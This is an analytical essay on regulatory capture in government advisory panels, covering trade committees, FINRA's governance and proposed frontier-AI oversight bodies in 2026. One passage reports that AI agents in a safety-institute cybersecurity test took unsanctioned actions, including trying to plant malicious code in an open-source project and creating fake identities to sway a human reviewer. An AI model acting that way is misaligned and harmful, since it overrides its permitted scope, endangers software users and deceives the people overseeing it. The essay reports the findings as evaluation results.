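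The European group recorded its disagreement more successfully. The footnote on long-term risks satisfied the two academics who had threatened to leave, and it briefly mentioned the other view. But it reduced a section to a sentence and did not name the members on each side, so officials learned much less from it than they would have from a minority report.

The group also had two opponents, Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, jointly lead the drafting of its later recommendations on regulation. They finished the draft, although Pachl called that part of the report "rather watered-down". Joint drafting can keep both sides working, but like a unanimity rule, it tends to produce vague text.

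None of the three organisers tried the remedy that Kaminski's argument points to, which lawyers call a penalty default. This is a rule that takes effect if the parties fail to agree, and they dislike it enough to bargain seriously to avoid it. NTIA could not have imposed one, because it has no power to regulate companies' use of personal data. Congress would have had to threaten one, such as a strict consent law.

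The threat of agency action also has to put pressure on the side that would otherwise be content with failure. The FCC could act if its committee broke down, but its chairman wanted to reduce local regulation, so the cities had the most to fear from a breakdown and the companies had little reason to compromise.

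## Testing whether a panel has been captured

Capture is hard to prove. The industry majority on the American broadband committee got much of what it wanted from the FCC, but it might have got the same without the committee, because the FCC's chairman already agreed.

Proving that an industry has shifted policy requires estimating what the government would have done without its influence, which nobody can observe. Researchers have tried indirect methods, such as comparing applicants who got panel seats with those who didn't, or firms that lobbied with firms that didn't.

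### Why seats and agreement prove little

Officials can ignore an industry that holds most of the seats, as the services committee found in 2018 over investor arbitration. A company with one seat can have a lot of influence if nobody else on the panel understands the subject.

Closed meetings are also weak evidence of capture. Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, looked for signs of "inappropriate influence" by testing how a committee's interest group members, the source of its legal authority and how often it met in private were correlated. The signs were strongest in committees that Congress and an agency had created jointly, especially some at the departments of Agriculture and Commerce. But some closures are justified, and Karty warned that the pattern might be limited to the previous six years, when the number of closed meetings had tripled.

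Agreement between a panel's advice and the government's policy may not be a sign of capture, because officials may choose advisers who already agree with them. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020), by Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel, found that the membership of American advisory committees shifts with the party in power. For example, a president who wants lower tariffs might appoint importers to a panel. If they recommend lower tariffs and the government adopts them, it might have done so without their advice.

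The industry may also be right. Suppose plant owners tell a ministry that the sensor it wants them to install corrodes within a year, and independent engineers confirm this. If the ministry drops the requirement, the owners save money and the public loses nothing.

A government's own account of whom it listened to can mislead. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. Counting references to industry's comments would therefore overestimate its influence.

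### Testing who gets a seat

In a 2001 article on interest groups and congressional control of agencies, Steven Balla and Jack Wright studied how the EPA filled advisory committee seats. Lee and You report in *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking* that Balla and Wright found applicants were more likely to get a seat if they were endorsed by a group that was actively lobbying members of Congress.

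This is some evidence against the suspicion that agency officials appoint their friends. If a panel has the same mix of groups as the debate in Congress, legislators can expect to hear from those groups when the agency strays from what Congress wanted. But a panel can match that debate and still be lopsided, because a group that cannot afford to lobby Congress may be missing from both. The test also measures only who got seats, not what they achieved.

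Testing for capture requires a list of everyone who applied, including those who were rejected. Lee and You asked the US government for such a list for all the trade committees active from 1997 to 2018. An official replied that no such records existed. Without a list, nobody can tell whether a company is missing from a trade committee because officials rejected it or because it never applied.

### Influence without a seat

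A company may also stay off a panel because it doesn't need a seat. Lee and You tested this at USTR, using the careers of people who worked there from 1997 to 2017. They identified 825 officials and found career histories for 459, mostly on LinkedIn. Of these, 195 had worked or lobbied for at least one of 167 firms with an interest in trade. One was Timothy Stratford, a lawyer for General Motors in China who took charge of China affairs at USTR in 2005.

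Lee and You then followed each firm for 21 years and compared its behaviour when it had more connections inside USTR and when it had fewer, allowing for changes that affected all firms in a given year. For each additional official who had joined USTR from the firm's side, the firm's chance of sitting on a trade committee the next year fell by five percentage points, from an average of 33%, and its lobbying spending fell by about 39%.

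These firms also lobbied less, which suggests that USTR wasn't keeping them off its committees to avoid looking biased, since that would have given them a reason to lobby more. Lee and You found no effect for firms that hired officials only after they left USTR. The fall in committee membership was about ten points when the official had joined USTR on an above-median salary, and too small to distinguish from zero when the salary was lower. This fits the idea that senior officials are more useful to their old employers.

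Lee and You argue that an official who already understands a firm's products and legal problems needs less explanation from it, so the firm has less reason to sit on panels or lobby. If so, a firm can have influence even when it participates little. But they measured seats and lobbying, not policy, so they did not show that firms whose former employees had become officials got better treatment. They also could not fully rule out that these firms had switched to informal contact, such as drinks with a former colleague. Either way, anyone testing a panel for capture needs to know where the officials who run it used to work.

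Decisions on tariffs offer a more direct measure of what firms get. In 2018 the United States began imposing new tariffs on most imports from China, and USTR let firms request exemptions for particular products. By 2020 it had received nearly 53,000 requests and granted about 13% of them. Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, matched the requests to public reports on lobbying. Every firm in the data had requested an exemption and been granted or denied it, so the researchers could compare firms that had lobbied on the tariffs with firms that had only filed a request, allowing for differences such as size, industry and campaign donations.

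Lobbying raised a firm's chance of an exemption by 10% to 16%. Eldes and colleagues call this large compared with the 13% approval rate, so they seem to mean percentage points. The gain rose with a firm's size, and the smallest firms gained little or nothing. USTR rejected most requests from firms that owned subsidiaries in China, whether or not they lobbied, even though many of these firms were large.

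Most of this lobbying targeted Congress, although USTR made the decisions. A company could therefore lose an argument on a trade committee and still get its own exemption with the help of a member of Congress. Someone who read only the committee's minutes would conclude that the company had failed.

These results show influence, which is only part of capture. Eldes and colleagues argue that officials treated lobbying as a sign of how badly a tariff would hurt a firm, and favoured large firms because more jobs depended on them. That may be a reasonable way to ration exemptions, though it disadvantages small firms that suffer as much but cannot pay a lobbyist. Firms that lobbied may also have had stronger cases in ways the data do not measure.

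### Whether access changes policy

Comparing countries can show whether policy differs where interest groups have better access to government. In *Firms, Trade Policy, and Special Interest Institutions*, Cha and Osgood studied rules and bodies that make it easier for such groups to influence policy, and their examples include the American trade advisory committees. They predicted that the effect of these rules and bodies on tariffs would depend on what an industry's large firms wanted.

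If a country's shoemakers struggle against imports and export nothing, they all want tariffs, so better access to government should lead to higher ones. If the largest shoemakers instead export some of their shoes or make them abroad, they have reason to prefer free trade. Better access should then lead to lower tariffs, because large firms can afford to use it and small ones often cannot. Cha and Osgood tested these predictions with tariff and trade data covering 19 million combinations of product, country and year, and the results were consistent with them.

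The study measured access mainly by each country's rules on corporate campaign donations, so it does not show what advisory panels do. Countries with permissive rules may also differ from others in ways that affect tariffs. But the study does show why researchers testing a panel need to establish what the companies wanted before deciding whether they got it. A researcher who assumed that captured trade policy always means high tariffs would take low tariffs as a sign of independence, even if the largest firms in the industry had pressed for them.

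### What researchers have found about AI

Most of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* feared that industry influence would lead to weak AI regulation or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted the 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. This concern is the opposite of what people assume when they treat capture as a plan by large developers to burden small ones with regulation.

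The interviews give an early map of how AI companies try to influence American policy.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Shaping which issues officials consider | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics and their research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
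| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts reflect interviewees' opinions about which channels matter, and the interviewers showed them a list of possible channels before asking. The interviewers also excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Even so, most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against jumping to that conclusion.

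The interviews also show why it is hard to say what the public interest requires. Between them, the experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the next most common goal in only seven.

Birhane and six colleagues (2026) take a much harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture: Mapping Industry Interference and Government Complicity*. Their findings include former policymakers who went to work for or advise major AI companies, large donations to political parties, and public officials who owned shares in companies under regulation, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Drawing on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, the researchers call for binding rules on contact between government and industry.

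Examples of donations and job moves are good reasons to investigate, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate have an obvious conflict of interest. But such examples cannot show how much these ties changed a law. Measuring that effect requires comparing decisions where the ties were present with similar decisions where they were absent, as Eldes and colleagues did with tariff requests.

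Tran and colleagues examined whether companies use technical evidence to dominate the regulatory process, as the theory of information capture predicts. They collected 2,664 substantial comments from companies and others on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies, which mostly cited websites. When companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed at the time, compared with 39% for universities.

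Tran and colleagues conclude that little evidence supports the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. I think this goes somewhat further than their evidence. The theory is about the volume of information, but they compared comments of equal length and excluded supplementary attachments. A company's main advantage may also be test results and cost figures that only it has, which it can assert without citing anything. And trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may leave legal citations to their associations.

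The study found that 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, ten companies and nine universities, accounted for about half of the cases in which an organisation cited its own work. An official worried about one-sided evidence should therefore check who produced each source, whichever side submitted it. Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence influenced regulators, because many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule.

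### Comparing advice on contested issues

The drug studies compared the votes of members with and without industry ties. For a panel that writes a joint report, a government can make a similar comparison by asking outside experts the same questions.

Suppose a panel on chemical plant safety makes 40 recommendations. On 25 of them, such as labelling storage tanks, the plant owners, unions and residents agreed from the start. The other 15 were contested, meaning the owners and other groups had stated different positions before the panel advised. The panel sided with the owners on 12 of these.

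The panel agreed with the owners on 37 of 40 recommendations, or 92.5%, but this figure is misleading because everyone wanted 25 of the 37. The owners could also lower it by opposing a few trivial proposals that they expected to pass anyway. On the 15 contested recommendations, the panel sided with the owners 12 times, or 80%. Even this does not show bias, because the owners may have had the better case on most of them.

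The government therefore gives the papers on all 15 issues to reviewers who have no financial ties to the industry, without telling them what the panel recommended. The reviewers side with the owners on seven issues.

| | Panel sided with owners | Reviewers sided with owners |
|---|---|---|
| 25 uncontested issues | 25 | 25 (assumed) |
| 15 contested issues | 12 (80%) | 7 (47%) |
| All 40 issues | 37 (92.5%) | 32 (80%) |

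On the 15 contested issues, the panel's advice favoured the owners 12 times, while the advice of people without ties who had read the same papers favoured them 7 times. This is the comparison to judge, because including the uncontested issues would shrink the gap from 33 percentage points to 12.5.

The gap could still be partly luck. Suppose the panel and the reviewers both sided with the owners on seven issues, and the panel alone did on five more. If each of those five disagreements had been equally likely to go either way, all five would favour the owners one time in 32. The evidence would be weaker if the panel alone had sided with the owners on eight issues and the reviewers alone on three. The gap would still be five, but chance would produce a split at least that favourable to the owners about one time in nine. A government can get a firmer answer by combining several years of advice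 or several similar panels.

#### What the gap cannot show

Reviewers without ties can be wrong. They may miss something that isn't in the papers but that the owners know from experience, such as a certain valve failing in cold weather. They may also be biased, for example by a long career spent arguing for stricter rules. Having three reviewers work separately would show how much they disagree. The panel should then see the reviewers' reasons and have a chance to answer them.

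The gap also doesn't show who caused it. The owners may have pressed the other members to agree, or officials may have filled the panel with people who already shared the owners' views. These problems need different remedies, because rules on how members debate would not help much if most members agreed with the owners before they were appointed.

Above all, the gap measures differences in advice, not the panel's effect on policy. Suppose the reviewers disagreed with the panel on five issues, and the government followed the panel on all five. If the government's draft from before the panel met already favoured the owners on three of them, the panel can have changed policy on only two. The owners might have influenced that draft by lobbying, but that would need a separate investigation. If the government reversed both decisions a year later, the panel's effect on policy would have been temporary.

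A small gap does not prove that a panel is independent. If the owners supplied nearly all the evidence, the reviewers might reach the same conclusions as the panel because they read the same one-sided papers. The reviewers should therefore be free to ask for more data and look for other studies. The test also misses any issue that never reached the agenda. Since agenda-setting was the channel the AI experts mentioned most, a government should also ask outside groups which subjects they wanted the panel to discuss.

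Counting issues also gives each one equal weight, though a cap on the owners' liability may matter more than the other 14 contested issues together. The owners may also exaggerate their opening positions. If they ask for a 120-day deadline when they want 60 days, a panel that gives them 60 appears to have refused their request. To limit these problems, someone outside the panel should record the positions and rank the issues by importance before the panel advises, so that nobody can choose the ranking to suit the result.

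Paying reviewers to consider every issue would be expensive, so a government could have them consider a few contested issues chosen at random each year, without telling the panel in advance which ones. This would take longer to reveal a pattern, but members would know that someone might check any of their advice.

### Records that a panel must keep

None of these tests works if the evidence is missing. Some records may have to stay confidential, but an auditor should be able to see them. The government and the panel should keep:

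- the names of everyone who applied for a seat, who endorsed them, and why officials chose or rejected them;
- members' employers, clients and funders, and the previous employers of the officials who run the panel;
- the written positions of members and outside groups on each issue before the panel discusses it;
- all the subjects that anyone proposed for the agenda, including those that officials turned down;
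- the evidence that the panel received, and who produced and paid for it;
- each draft, with the name of whoever asked for each major change, and the final votes;
- the government's own position before it received the advice, and the policy it adopted afterwards;
- contacts outside the panel between officials and members' employers or trade associations on the same issues.

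## How frontier AI developers advise governments now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have sat on government boards since at least 2024. In the United States, though, much of their recent advice has come through direct talks with the White House, which are not covered by the rules on balanced membership for advisory panels. On 29 September 2026, President Trump had lunch at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Elon Musk (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). Trump said that AI leaders "have to self-police" the technology.

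### What sets this industry apart

There are very few frontier developers. An American trade committee can have up to 50 members, but only six companies signed the accord that Trump announced on the day of the lunch. Each is important enough to get its own meeting with senior officials, so none needs a panel seat to be heard. Their small number also weakens some of the usual protections for confidential information. Even if a panel leaves names out of its published summary, informed readers may guess which of the six companies made a remark.

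These companies hold most of the important knowledge. An AI developer cannot examine a rival's unreleased model, so it cannot check claims about it the way a garment maker can check claims about a rival's brassiere by buying one. Government testers can do some of this checking. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during a cybersecurity test, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*. These included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project and to create fake identities to influence a human reviewer. The institute attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the models with their safeguards turned off, which presumably required the developers' help, so even a government with its own testers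 depends on the companies for access.

Some findings are also dangerous to publish. In July 2026 the US government started the Gold Eagle initiative, in which AI developers, operators of critical infrastructure and federal agencies share information about security flaws that advanced models have found. CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* reported that they also coordinate the repairs. A public meeting about an unrepaired flaw in a water system would help attackers. But this reason for secrecy usually ends once the operators fix the flaw, and it does not justify keeping secret everything that embarrasses a developer. The British institute, for example, published how many unsanctioned actions it had seen and which models took them, without revealing a usable method of attack.

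Finally, the technology and the policy change quickly. In June 2026 American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In July officials were considering a new regulator, in August they were finishing a voluntary testing framework, in September they had the accord, and in October Trump created a task force. A panel that met six times a year, like the trade committees, would have met two or three times over those months.

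### Where the companies' interests differ

#### Developers and deployers

Deployers, the companies that use AI models built by others, want more influence over AI policy. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. In an open letter, they complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

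John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills about two problems. The first is that developers must report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. A bank could therefore keep using a model to screen payments for weeks after the developer had reported a fault to the government. The interests of developers and these businesses conflict here, because developers have commercial reasons not to alarm their customers.

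The second problem is a sudden shutdown. If the government or a developer switches off a model after a safety incident, companies that have built it into critical systems may face new dangers. Deployers and developers are closer on this question. Anthropic and OpenAI both complained that the government's June interventions were excessive, and a deployer that depends on their models has its own reasons to want fewer of them. An official deciding when to halt a dangerous model should therefore not treat deployers as a check on developers. The people most likely to disagree with developers are those the model could harm without benefiting them.

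The claim that deployers have been left out is also somewhat exaggerated, because operators of critical infrastructure take part in Gold Eagle. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spent the summer recruiting for a second group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which planned to work with the administration on AI risks. CNA reported that the outreach covered more than 40 companies in banking, energy, water, airlines and other industries. Deployers do have a fair complaint about the rules for developers, since the administration discussed its draft testing framework with Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable.

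The Deployer Council is a lobby group that also wants to persuade a sceptical public of AI's benefits. A government could learn from the council's members what happens when a model fails at work, but should not count them as representatives of consumers.

#### Open and closed models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model. In August the administration's voluntary framework was expected to ask for government testing of the most advanced closed models but to exempt open-weight models developed in the United States.

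That exemption would give a company that releases open weights an advantage over a closed competitor, which would have to spend time and money on tests. Each company could make a reasonable argument that also serves its own interests. The closed developer could say that open models need testing more, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The open developer could answer that outside researchers can examine its model.

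Deployers also have a stake in this dispute. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers need not worry that the developer will switch the model off, but must find and install any safety fixes itself.

#### Chip makers and model makers

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, was among the companies that saw the draft framework and signed the accord. It sells more chips when more companies train larger models, whichever of them succeeds. A rule that slowed training would reduce its sales, even if established developers welcomed the rule for also holding back their competitors.

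The clearest conflict is over exports. In 2025 Anthropic publicly supported tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia publicly criticised its arguments. Under the limits, Nvidia loses customers and Anthropic's Chinese competitors lose computing power. Officials judging whether the limits work could learn from both companies, since Nvidia knows where its chips go and Anthropic knows how much a chip shortage slows research. But Google makes both chips and models, so officials cannot always separate chipmakers from model developers.

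### The bodies compared

Governments have tried several arrangements since 2024. Some of those below are advisory panels, and others are ways for companies to influence policy without a panel.

| Body | Who takes part | Who chooses them | What is public | Output or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety and Security Board, 2024–2025 | 22 people at first, from AI developers, chip makers, infrastructure companies, civil rights groups, universities and government | The homeland security secretary | Members' names and the final framework | A voluntary framework in November 2024 |
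| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, filled from March 2026 | Up to 24 members | The President | FACA's rules on meetings and records apply | Advice on all of science and technology |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, with no seats as such | The President and the companies | The text | Voluntary commitments |
| US Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Federal officials, who consult outsiders | The President | The names of the main officials | None when Trump announced it |
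| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 experts independent of AI providers | The European Commission | Experts' declarations of interests | Warnings and advice about general-purpose models |
| EU advisory forum | Companies, small firms, civil society, academics and some public bodies | The Commission | A yearly report | Advice to the Commission and member states |
| Canada's two groups, 2025 | Researchers on one, mostly business and research leaders on the other | The federal government | Members' names | Advice on safety from one and on adoption from the other |
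| Canada's National Council on AI, October 2026 | 13 people from business, research and public life | The Prime Minister | Members' names | None when the government announced it |

#### The American boards

The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 board came closest to a mixed panel for frontier AI. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia, along with the chief executive of Delta Air Lines, civil rights leaders and a state governor. About seven months after announcing the members, the department published a framework developed with them. The framework suggested what cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments should each do to keep AI safe in systems such as power and water.

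This shows that such different members can work on one document, but the test was easy because the framework was voluntary and a company lost little by accepting it. Nobody knows whether the board could have agreed on a rule that forced developers to delay a model. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, which ended the board.

The President's science council covers a much wider range of subjects, from medicine to energy, so an official who needs to know how to test an AI model would probably want a more specialised group. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named the council's "first members" on 25 March. The President can therefore change the mix of interests by filling the remaining seats, subject to FACA's vague requirement of balance.

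#### The accord and the task force

The White House accord settled matters on which a government might otherwise have consulted an advisory panel. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No deployer or consumer group signed. The companies can break the accord without legal penalty, so it depends on their wish to keep the government's goodwill.

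Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

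Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This list is broader than any American trade committee's, but the officials need not give each group equal time. FACA does not apply to a group of only federal officials, or to their one-to-one talks with executives. The task force could therefore hear from OpenAI every week and from a consumer group once a year, and the public would have no right under that law to learn about it.

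The officials' earlier careers matter too. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, and Kupor was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. This experience may help them judge what companies tell them, but it may also make some companies' arguments more familiar to them than a union's.

#### Europe's two panels

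The EU's AI Act separates independent experts from interest groups. Members of its scientific panel must be independent of AI providers, whereas companies had a large share of the seats in the expert group of 2018. The panel can alert the Commission if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a model's provider if the panel needs it for its work. Outsiders can therefore get facts that only the developer has, provided that they know what to ask for and the Commission agrees.

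Companies can seek seats on the separate advisory forum. The Act requires its membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and to balance large and small firms within the commercial group. This is more specific than FACA's requirement to balance "points of view", but it does not mention developers and deployers. The Commission could fill the commercial seats with companies that only build AI, or only use it, and still comply.

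#### Canada's split and its new council

In March 2025 Canada divided its advisers into two groups. The new Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had warned about catastrophic risks from AI. The government also added executives from the AI start-ups Cohere and AltaML, the retailer Canadian Tire and the consulting firm CGI to its existing Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that the council would advise on what was holding back the use of AI and on how to build the necessary computing power.

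Each group matched a complaint that ministers were hearing. Start-up leaders thought the government worried too much about risk, while some researchers thought companies were ignoring safety for profit. Separate groups let the government hear each complaint in detail, but neither side had to answer the other. Bengio and Elissa Strome, who oversaw the national AI strategy at a research institute, sat on both groups and could relay arguments between them.

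Some of the researchers also had ties to industry. Joëlle Pineau, a member of the safety group, was a professor at McGill University and led a research laboratory at Meta. David Duvenaud had tested Anthropic's models for signs that they were trying to deceive or sabotage users. Both had knowledge that a pure academic might lack, but Pineau still worked for a company with a stake in the advice.

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026, again putting researchers and business people on the same body. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) lists all 13 members. None is a current executive of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and none represents a union or a consumer group.

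Carney's office said the council would give independent advice. The council is independent in the sense that no frontier developer has a representative on it, but many members have commercial or government ties. Ajay Agrawal and Jordan Jacobs co-founded firms that invest in AI, and Sanja Fidler started an AI company after leading a laboratory at Nvidia. Bengio's research organisation has received money from the Canadian government, and Valérie Pisano's institute, Mila, has been negotiating for more. Patrick Pichette runs a government agency. An adviser who needs the government's money may be reluctant to criticise its plans. This is a different problem from industry influence and needs its own disclosure rule.

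### Proposals for a self-regulatory organisation

An advisory panel leaves every decision to officials. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving some of the work to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces the industry's rules under a public regulator's supervision. Under his plan, a board of independent technical experts would review AI models. The organisation would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Industry would pay for the staff and computing power.

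The Trump administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). An independent regulator would vet models and report to the SEC. Financial firms and AI companies would both have a larger role in setting the safety standards.

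| | Hassabis's proposal | The administration's reported plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews models | A board of independent technical experts | An independent regulator, with industry input |
| Who supervises it | The federal government | The SEC |
| Who pays | Industry | Undecided in July |
| Main role for companies | Funding the work | Helping to set standards |

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk of SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan. Altman and Musk are usually bitter rivals, but they had the same interest here because American developers had complained about unpredictable government interventions and all would gain from a settled procedure. Their support is good evidence that the plan suits developers, but little evidence of whether the tests would be strict enough.

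There is a case for such a body. A government agency may be unable to match the salaries that AI companies pay, and the tests need a lot of expensive computing power. Compared with a panel that meets every two months, a regulator with technical staff would also be better placed to set limits within which companies could decide for themselves.

The main difficulty is that the organisation would depend on so few companies for its funding. If six developers shared the cost equally, each would provide about 17% of the budget, and one that threatened to leave could put the organisation in serious financial trouble. A compulsory fee would solve this but would need a law. The September accord took a weaker approach and relied on each company's own controls and auditor.

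### Who controls FINRA's board

Both plans used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation, funded by American brokerage firms, that regulates those firms under the SEC's supervision. FINRA says its board has 12 public governors, ten industry governors and its chief executive. Public governors must have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory organisation. Under the rules in FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), three of the industry seats are for small firms, one is for a medium-sized firm and three are for large firms, so the biggest brokers cannot take every industry seat.

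The two-seat difference between public and industry governors matters in a close vote. If all ten industry governors and the chief executive vote together, they have 11 of the 23 votes, so to win they still need one public governor to vote with them or two to stay away.

#### Where the rule came from

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed it. It was supposed to stop Nasdaq's market makers, the dealers who quote the prices at which they will buy and sell shares, from cheating investors. On 8 August 1996 the SEC brought a case against the NASD, finding in its *Order Instituting Public Proceedings* that the association had not properly investigated some misconduct or enforced some rules, and that market makers had undue influence over its work.

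The association promised reforms to settle the case, including greater public involvement on its boards and policy committees, protection of its staff from members' commercial interests, and professional officers for disciplinary hearings (SEC, 1996). An independent consultant would report on whether the association kept its promises.

The association had begun to change its board before the SEC's order, though some accounts credit the order with creating the majority of outsiders. It had commissioned a review by a committee under former senator Warren Rudman, and according to a speech published by the SEC, the reorganisation came from that committee's advice. An SEC notice from July 1996, before the order, already describes a board of nine to 13 governors, most of them "Non-industry". The order then made it much harder for the association to reverse the change.

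That July notice required only two "public" governors. The wider "non-industry" category could include executives of companies whose shares traded on Nasdaq. Those companies were the market's customers, roughly as deployers are AI developers' customers. An AI regulator could therefore claim a non-industry majority while giving most of its outside seats to deployers such as banks and airlines, who would help on incident reports but not on harm to the public.

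FINRA took over in 2007, when the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC (2007) approved a board with public and industry seats, including some for member firms.

#### The request to reverse it

FINRA reportedly asked the SEC on 2 November 2026 to let industry governors outnumber public ones. The source is *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article about the filing from Bureaucracy Times, a small news site.

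| | Present arrangement | Reported proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Board size | 23 | 13 to 20 |
| Larger group | Public, by two seats | Industry, by one or two seats |
| Public share of seats, leaving out the chief executive | 55% | 42% to 47% |
| Longest consecutive service | Six years | Nine years |
| Audit committee | Public majority | Public majority |

When the chief executive also has a vote, industry governors must outnumber public governors by at least two to hold a majority. On a 20-member board with ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive, industry has half the votes, one short of a majority. On a 13-member board with seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, industry can win every vote alone.

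The proposal would also allow industry majorities on the nominating and regulatory policy committees. The board appoints public governors from candidates its nominating committee puts forward, according to a FINRA announcement. Industry governors could therefore gain control over which public governors are chosen, even though public governors are supposed to balance them.

FINRA argues that the old danger has passed because the association sold Nasdaq in 2006. It adds that its professional staff make the enforcement decisions, its hearings are independent, the SEC supervises it, and the change would bring in more industry expertise. The sale did remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but brokers still benefit from mild rules and light penalties.

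PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* argues that industry has substantial control of FINRA even though public governors now hold a majority. PIABA's members are lawyers who earn their living representing investors in disputes with FINRA's member brokers, so they are not neutral. Still, a public governor who works part-time and depends on the staff for information may find it hard to challenge ten people who run brokerage firms.

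An AI regulator on this model would begin with weaker safeguards than FINRA has. The SEC has regulated securities for about 90 years and can judge whether FINRA's rules on brokers make sense. It has no comparable experience testing AI models, and as of July the administration's plan left the SEC's role undecided. If the supervisor cannot evaluate the tests, the public depends much more on who sits on the regulator's board.

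## A worked design for a panel with frontier AI developers

Suppose a government wants advice on what tests an AI model must pass before its developer may release it. The panel designed here has 15 members, four of them from developers. All numbers in the design are illustrative.

The panel might consider how many times testers should let a model try to break into a copy of a water company's network with its safeguards switched on. The developer may release the model only if every attempt fails. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing a test of 30 attempts (0.99^30), but only a 5% chance of passing 300. Developers might prefer 30 attempts because a longer test costs more and delays the release, while the water company's customers would rather have 300.

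### What the panel would do

The panel would advise on standards but would not run the tests. This follows *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It recommends separating the work of writing standards, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. AI companies could pay for the tools but not for the standards, and institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to debt issuers that paid the agencies rating their debt, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

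Developers can also influence standards by helping to decide how AI models are evaluated. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models, would develop its methods together with the developers. Discussing this proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) argues that whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. She recommends that the public body keep final authorship, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. The panel's staff would therefore write the first draft of each recommendation, the developers would comment on it, and the government would write the final standard.

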